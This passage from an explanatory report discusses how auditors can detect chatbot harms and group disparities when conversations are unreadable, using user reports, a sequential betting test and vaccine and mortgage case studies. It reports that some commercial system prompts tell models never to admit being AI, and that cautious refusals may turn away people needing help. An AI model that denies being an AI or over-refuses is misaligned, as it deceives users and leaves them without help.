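The comparison favours SHIP because its developers designed it to answer questions known in advance, while Urania is meant for open-ended exploration. The correct answers for WildChat also came from a three-level classification like SHIP's, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped SHIP. SHIP still got 28% to 47% of the factual questions wrong, and a larger epsilon did not consistently improve its results, so privacy noise can't explain all its errors.

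SHIP also did badly when the order of events mattered. When used to record how conversations moved from one topic to the next, it mostly reported short sequences and lost the long ones, even at an epsilon of 10. Each long sequence is rare, though its topics may be common. Some harms develop through long sequences, for example when a user moves from homework to loneliness to self-harm over many messages.

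An auditor who already knows the harm and the affected group could use SHIP to track both over time, if the group is large enough that noise doesn't obscure its numbers. To learn about a harm nobody has thought to ask about, the auditor may have to rely on the people who experienced it.

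## Detecting harm from reports when conversations cannot be read

Clio, Urania and SHIP all need a program that reads users' conversations. Some AI services now rule this out by deleting the text as soon as they have answered, running the model on the user's own device, or processing requests in a secure enclave that the operator can't look into. An auditor of such a service depends mainly on what users choose to report.

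### What operators can still see

In a zero-retention contract, an AI company typically promises a business customer not to store prompts and replies after delivering each reply. The company's servers still process readable text, so it can run a safety classifier during processing and keep the verdict, along with account and billing records. The customer may also keep its own log. If the lender ran a chatbot for applicants under such a contract, an auditor would have to ask the lender for the conversations.

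When a model runs entirely on a phone, its developer has even less information and learns only what the app sends back, such as crash reports or noisy totals like those Apple collected about IDs in Wallet.

According to The Next Web, the version of Siri that Apple announced in June 2026 handles simple requests on the device and sends moderately complex ones to Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the most demanding requests now go to Google's data centres under the same rules. The servers keep nothing after a request, and no administrator has special access while they run. Apple planned to phase in the full protections at Google over the summer. In the original 2024 design of Private Cloud Compute, only logs and metrics that Apple had specified in advance could leave a server.

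Google launched a similar system in November 2025 for features such as summaries of recordings on Pixel phones. *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025) promises that nobody but the user can access the data, "not even Google". A relay also hides users' IP addresses. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design, encryption and relay, according to InfoQ (2025). That review covered who can read the data, so a service could pass it and still produce worse summaries in some languages than in others.

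WhatsApp's system first handled message summaries and writing suggestions. Since May 2026 it has also run Incognito Chat, a feature for talking to Meta's AI. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) says that Meta does not read or save these conversations. The feature was still rolling out in August, according to Meta's website. *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built to Be Fully Private* reports that WhatsApp can see only that an account used the feature.

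Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, lists what can leave the enclave:

- log messages that match an approved list
- numeric counters, and figures on processor and memory use
- web searches in plain text, without the user's identity, limited to 100 characters each and five per prompt

Users can turn off the web searches. Some models inside the enclave may classify what users write, but Meta designed the system so that the company can't infer the results, even from the amount of traffic between programs. If a classifier flagged thousands of messages about self-harm, Meta should not be able to tell.

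In a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at Surrey University, warned of a lack of accountability with WhatsApp's Incognito Chat. If someone died after using it, nobody could retrieve the messages to find out whether the chatbot had contributed. WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, said the AI would err on the side of caution and refuse requests that could be harmful. Quartz (2026) adds that it may also reroute some of these requests. Refusals can also do harm if they turn away people who need help, and Meta can't review them afterwards.

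### Checks that need no conversations

Outsiders who cannot read users' conversations with a public chatbot can still send it test prompts. They can also examine its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,249 instructions from 88 commercial products. About 40% of the products had at least one instruction that worked against users' interests, such as an order never to admit to being an AI.

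Private Processing can record a fingerprint of its system prompt in a public log. If Meta showed an auditor the prompt, the auditor could use the fingerprint to confirm that the service used it. However, the security firm Secorizon reported in May that, of the 40 log sections it examined, 30 had not advanced beyond their starting number and 10 were uninitialised. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) points out that this casts doubt on the outside check but does not show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

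### What messaging services learned

For years, encrypted messaging services have had to detect abuse without reading messages. In 2021, Pfefferkorn surveyed online services about how they detect abuse (*Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, 2022). The 13 respondents came from 11 organisations, which together served billions of people. Pfefferkorn asked them which of three methods their service found most useful against each of 12 kinds of abuse. The table gives the number of votes for each method for eight of these kinds of abuse.

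| Kind of abuse | User reports | Automated scanning of content | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate speech | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-harm | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Bots | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sexual exploitation of children, such as grooming | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | 2 | 7 | 0 |

User reports came first for nine of the 12 kinds of abuse. Metadata is information about an account or message other than its content, such as an IP address or the number of messages sent per minute. All nine services that used metadata to detect abuse used it against spam and bots, but only two used it against hate speech and one against self-harm. Metadata can reveal an account that sends 500 messages a minute, but it can't distinguish a single cruel message from a kind one.

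These are opinions from a small sample recruited largely through professional contacts. The survey predates ChatGPT and did not define "most useful". In messaging, many reports come from people who received something they didn't want. When both sides want the exchange, as with some abuse imagery, neither has a reason to report it. Similarly, a user who gets a chatbot's help to stalk someone has no reason to report the conversation, and the victim never sees it.

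### Comparing reports with a group's share of users

Reports are more useful for finding disparities if an auditor can compare them with the population that uses the system. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) shows what this comparison can establish.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 100,000 of them in group B, and receives 1,000 reports of harmful advice, 200 of them from group B. The group is 10% of users and files 20% of reports. Its members file 2 reports per 1,000 users, and everyone else files 0.89, so the group appears to suffer harm at 2.25 times the rate of other users:

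(20% / 10%) / (80% / 90%) = **2.25**

This is the true ratio only if both groups report the same share of harms. The next table assumes that all reports are genuine and that other users report one harm in ten. Those users would then have suffered 8,000 harms, a rate of 0.89%.

| Group B reports | Harms in group B | Harm rate in group B | True ratio to other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harm in 20 (half as readily) | 4,000 | 4% | 4.5 |
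| One harm in 10 (equally readily) | 2,000 | 2% | 2.25 |
| One harm in 5 (twice as readily) | 1,000 | 1% | About 1.1 |

The same 1,000 reports are therefore consistent with a very large disparity and with almost none.

Dai and colleagues compare the group with the average of all users, including the group itself, which gives a ratio of 2.0 here instead of 2.25. They show that an auditor needs only an upper limit on how much the group over-reports:

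harm rate relative to average ≥ (share of reports / share of users) / *b*

where *b* is the most that the group's number of reports per harm could exceed the average. If *b* is 1.25, group B's harm rate is at least 2.0 / 1.25, or 1.6 times the average. The count of reports includes mistaken ones, so *b* has to allow for those too. The reports themselves provide no way to estimate *b*, so the auditor has to assume it or find other evidence.

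The auditor also needs to know the group's share of users and which reporters belong to the group. Reporters can state their group, but an operator that sees only which accounts used a feature doesn't know, for example, how many of those users are disabled. If group B were 15% of users instead of the assumed 10%, its report rate would be 1.42 times that of other users, not 2.25 times.

### Raising an alarm as reports arrive

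Reports come in one at a time, and waiting for a year's worth would leave people exposed to the harm. Dai and colleagues therefore test after every report. One of their methods uses the same idea of betting with imaginary money as the audits by Zhou and colleagues:

1. List the groups and each one's share of users.
2. Choose how overrepresented a group must be to cause concern, say 1.5 times its share of users.
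3. Start with one unit of money for each group, and bet that its share of reports is above that limit.
4. After each report, update every group's money and adjust the size of the next bet.
5. Raise an alarm if any group's money reaches the number of groups divided by the acceptable chance of a false alarm.

Group B makes up 10% of users, and its limit is 15% of reports. With a stake of 0.4, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.15), or 1.34. A report from anyone else multiplies it by 1 − 0.4 × 0.15, or 0.94. If the group's true share of reports is 15%, the average multiplier is exactly 1.

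With ten groups and a 10% chance of a false alarm, the money has to reach 100 units. This takes roughly 500 reports if group B really files 20% of them. With 100 groups, the target rises to 1,000 units, but reaching it takes only about 50% more reports, so an auditor can watch many combinations of age, sex and ethnicity. Overrepresentation takes many more reports to detect in small groups. A group that is 1% of users and files 2% of reports is just as overrepresented as group B, but the test would need about 6,000 reports to find it among ten groups.

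The limit on false alarms applies to the group's share of reports, so a group that complains more readily can set off a statistically correct alarm even if it isn't harmed more often.

### Tests on vaccine and mortgage data

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. American patients, doctors and manufacturers had sent the reports to a national database. The researchers divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and replayed the reports in order. They set the limit for each group's share of reports at twice its share of vaccinated people. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the highest risk.

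The replay was easier than real monitoring because the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. They had to estimate the number of vaccinated people in each group by multiplying its age share by its sex share. They could not test for differences by ethnicity because the reports did not record it.

For the second test, the researchers used data on about 183,000 people who had applied to three large American mortgage lenders in 2019. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No applicant had filed a report, so they simulated reports from refused applicants under three assumptions about who complains. They compared 115 combinations of race, sex and age, leaving out any with less than 0.1% of applicants. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test raised its first alarm.

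| Who complains | Limit of 1.2 times the group's share | Limit of 1.8 times |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 16,425, with no alarm in one of 100 runs |
| Everyone who was refused | 519 | 9,977 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 4,629 |

At the lower limit, the groups the test flagged first experienced the harm at 1.65 to 1.70 times the average rate, so the alarms were justified. The test was quickest when most complaints came from people who had not experienced the harm, because their reports made some groups look more overrepresented than they should have. A faster but less strict test was more susceptible to misleading reports. In one setting, the groups it flagged first had a harm rate only 1.05 times the average.

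Auditors can start with a low limit and, without invalidating the result, raise it as reports accumulate. This seems the best approach, as long as they treat the first alarm as a reason to investigate.

### Who does not report

People can report only what they notice. A rejected loan applicant doesn't know that the lender approved a similar applicant from another group. A user who believes a wrong answer about two medicines has no reason to complain unless they fall ill and connect the illness to the answer. The worst harms can leave the victim unable to report anything.

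Some users notice a problem but don't report it. Pfefferkorn cites a survey in which most minors were confident that they could use reporting tools, but fewer than half had used them to report potentially harmful encounters online. Many felt that none of the menu options fitted what had happened. Services can fix their menus more easily than they can help users who fear the authorities or struggle to write in the service's main language.

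Liu, Bhandaram and Garg measured under-reporting of problems to city services, such as fallen trees. They used the speed at which duplicate reports arrive after the first to estimate how readily people in an area report problems. They found substantial differences between richer and poorer neighbourhoods in New York and Chicago. The method needs several witnesses to the same event, and a private conversation with a chatbot usually has only one.

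That witness may also have no evidence. Closing the app or locking the phone ends an Incognito Chat session and removes its context. Someone who learns the next day that the advice was dangerous can't prove it without a screenshot or copy. WhatsApp does let people export a record of their requests to Private Processing and the replies, with technical proof of which software handled them. But this feature is off by default, and the export omits messages that are no longer available. To make reports more useful, a service could offer to attach the conversation before deleting it.

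### False and coordinated reports

Honest users often report things by mistake. When Twitter let users in three countries report misinformation, only about 10% of the reports were actionable, according to Pfefferkorn. If such mistakes are equally common in every group, they add reports without changing each group's share of the total much. Organised campaigns are a bigger problem. A 2021 ProPublica investigation described WhatsApp users in Brazil and Mexico who gave messaging groups offensive names and then reported them, which led an automated system to ban the groups. A moderator estimated that there were tens of thousands of these reports at the peak.

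Far fewer false reports would be enough to mislead an auditor. If group B makes up 10% of users and files 100 of 1,000 genuine reports, 125 false reports in its name would raise its share of reports to 20%. The group would then appear to suffer harm at 2.25 times the rate of other users. A company's defenders could also use false reports to hide a real disparity. If group B had filed 200 of the 1,000 genuine reports, 1,000 false reports in the name of other users would lower its share to 10%.

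Accepting only one report per verified account would make both tactics harder, but it might deter people who want to stay anonymous. Private Processing already uses anonymous credentials, which prove that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp app without identifying the user. A reporting system could use similar credentials to limit repeat reports. Such credentials would not stop a campaign by thousands of real users.

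### Users who audit together

Some harms become visible only when users compare their results. WeAudit, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, lets users of generative AI compare the outputs for different prompts side by side, discuss them with others and report problems in a form that developers can act on. The researchers evaluated it in a three-week study with users and in interviews with generative AI developers.

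Users of a private chatbot could test it by asking the same question in several languages or dialects and pooling the replies. They would know which phrasings are realistic in their own community, and outside auditors often don't. But participants choose what to test, so their findings can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. As volunteers, they may also differ from the users most at risk.

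### Incident databases and reporting duties

Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, mostly collect accounts of individual failures from the news. They help auditors learn what can go wrong, but they over-represent dramatic events and don't record how many people used each system without trouble. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai et al., 2025) explicitly excludes such databases from its method, which needs many individual reports about one system. It cites research on two possible sources of these reports: users' feedback on software that writes up medical consultations, and three years of posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Forum posts can reveal a new problem, but they rarely state the writer's ethnicity or age.

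Incident-reporting laws also focus on individual events. The lender's 15-point approval gap would not count as a critical safety incident under California's narrow definition, because it results from hundreds of ordinary loan refusals.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could count. Providers of high-risk systems must report these incidents, but most general chatbots are not high-risk systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Article 85 lets anyone complain to the national regulator about a suspected breach of the Act, but it does not require the regulator to compare complaints with each group's share of users. The regulator could therefore receive hundreds of complaints without detecting a disparity.

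A provider of a high-risk system must generally report a serious incident once it has established a likely link between the system and the harm, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. A provider that can't read conversations will usually become aware of an incident only when a user or a relative comes forward, and it can confirm the link only if that person kept a copy of the conversation.
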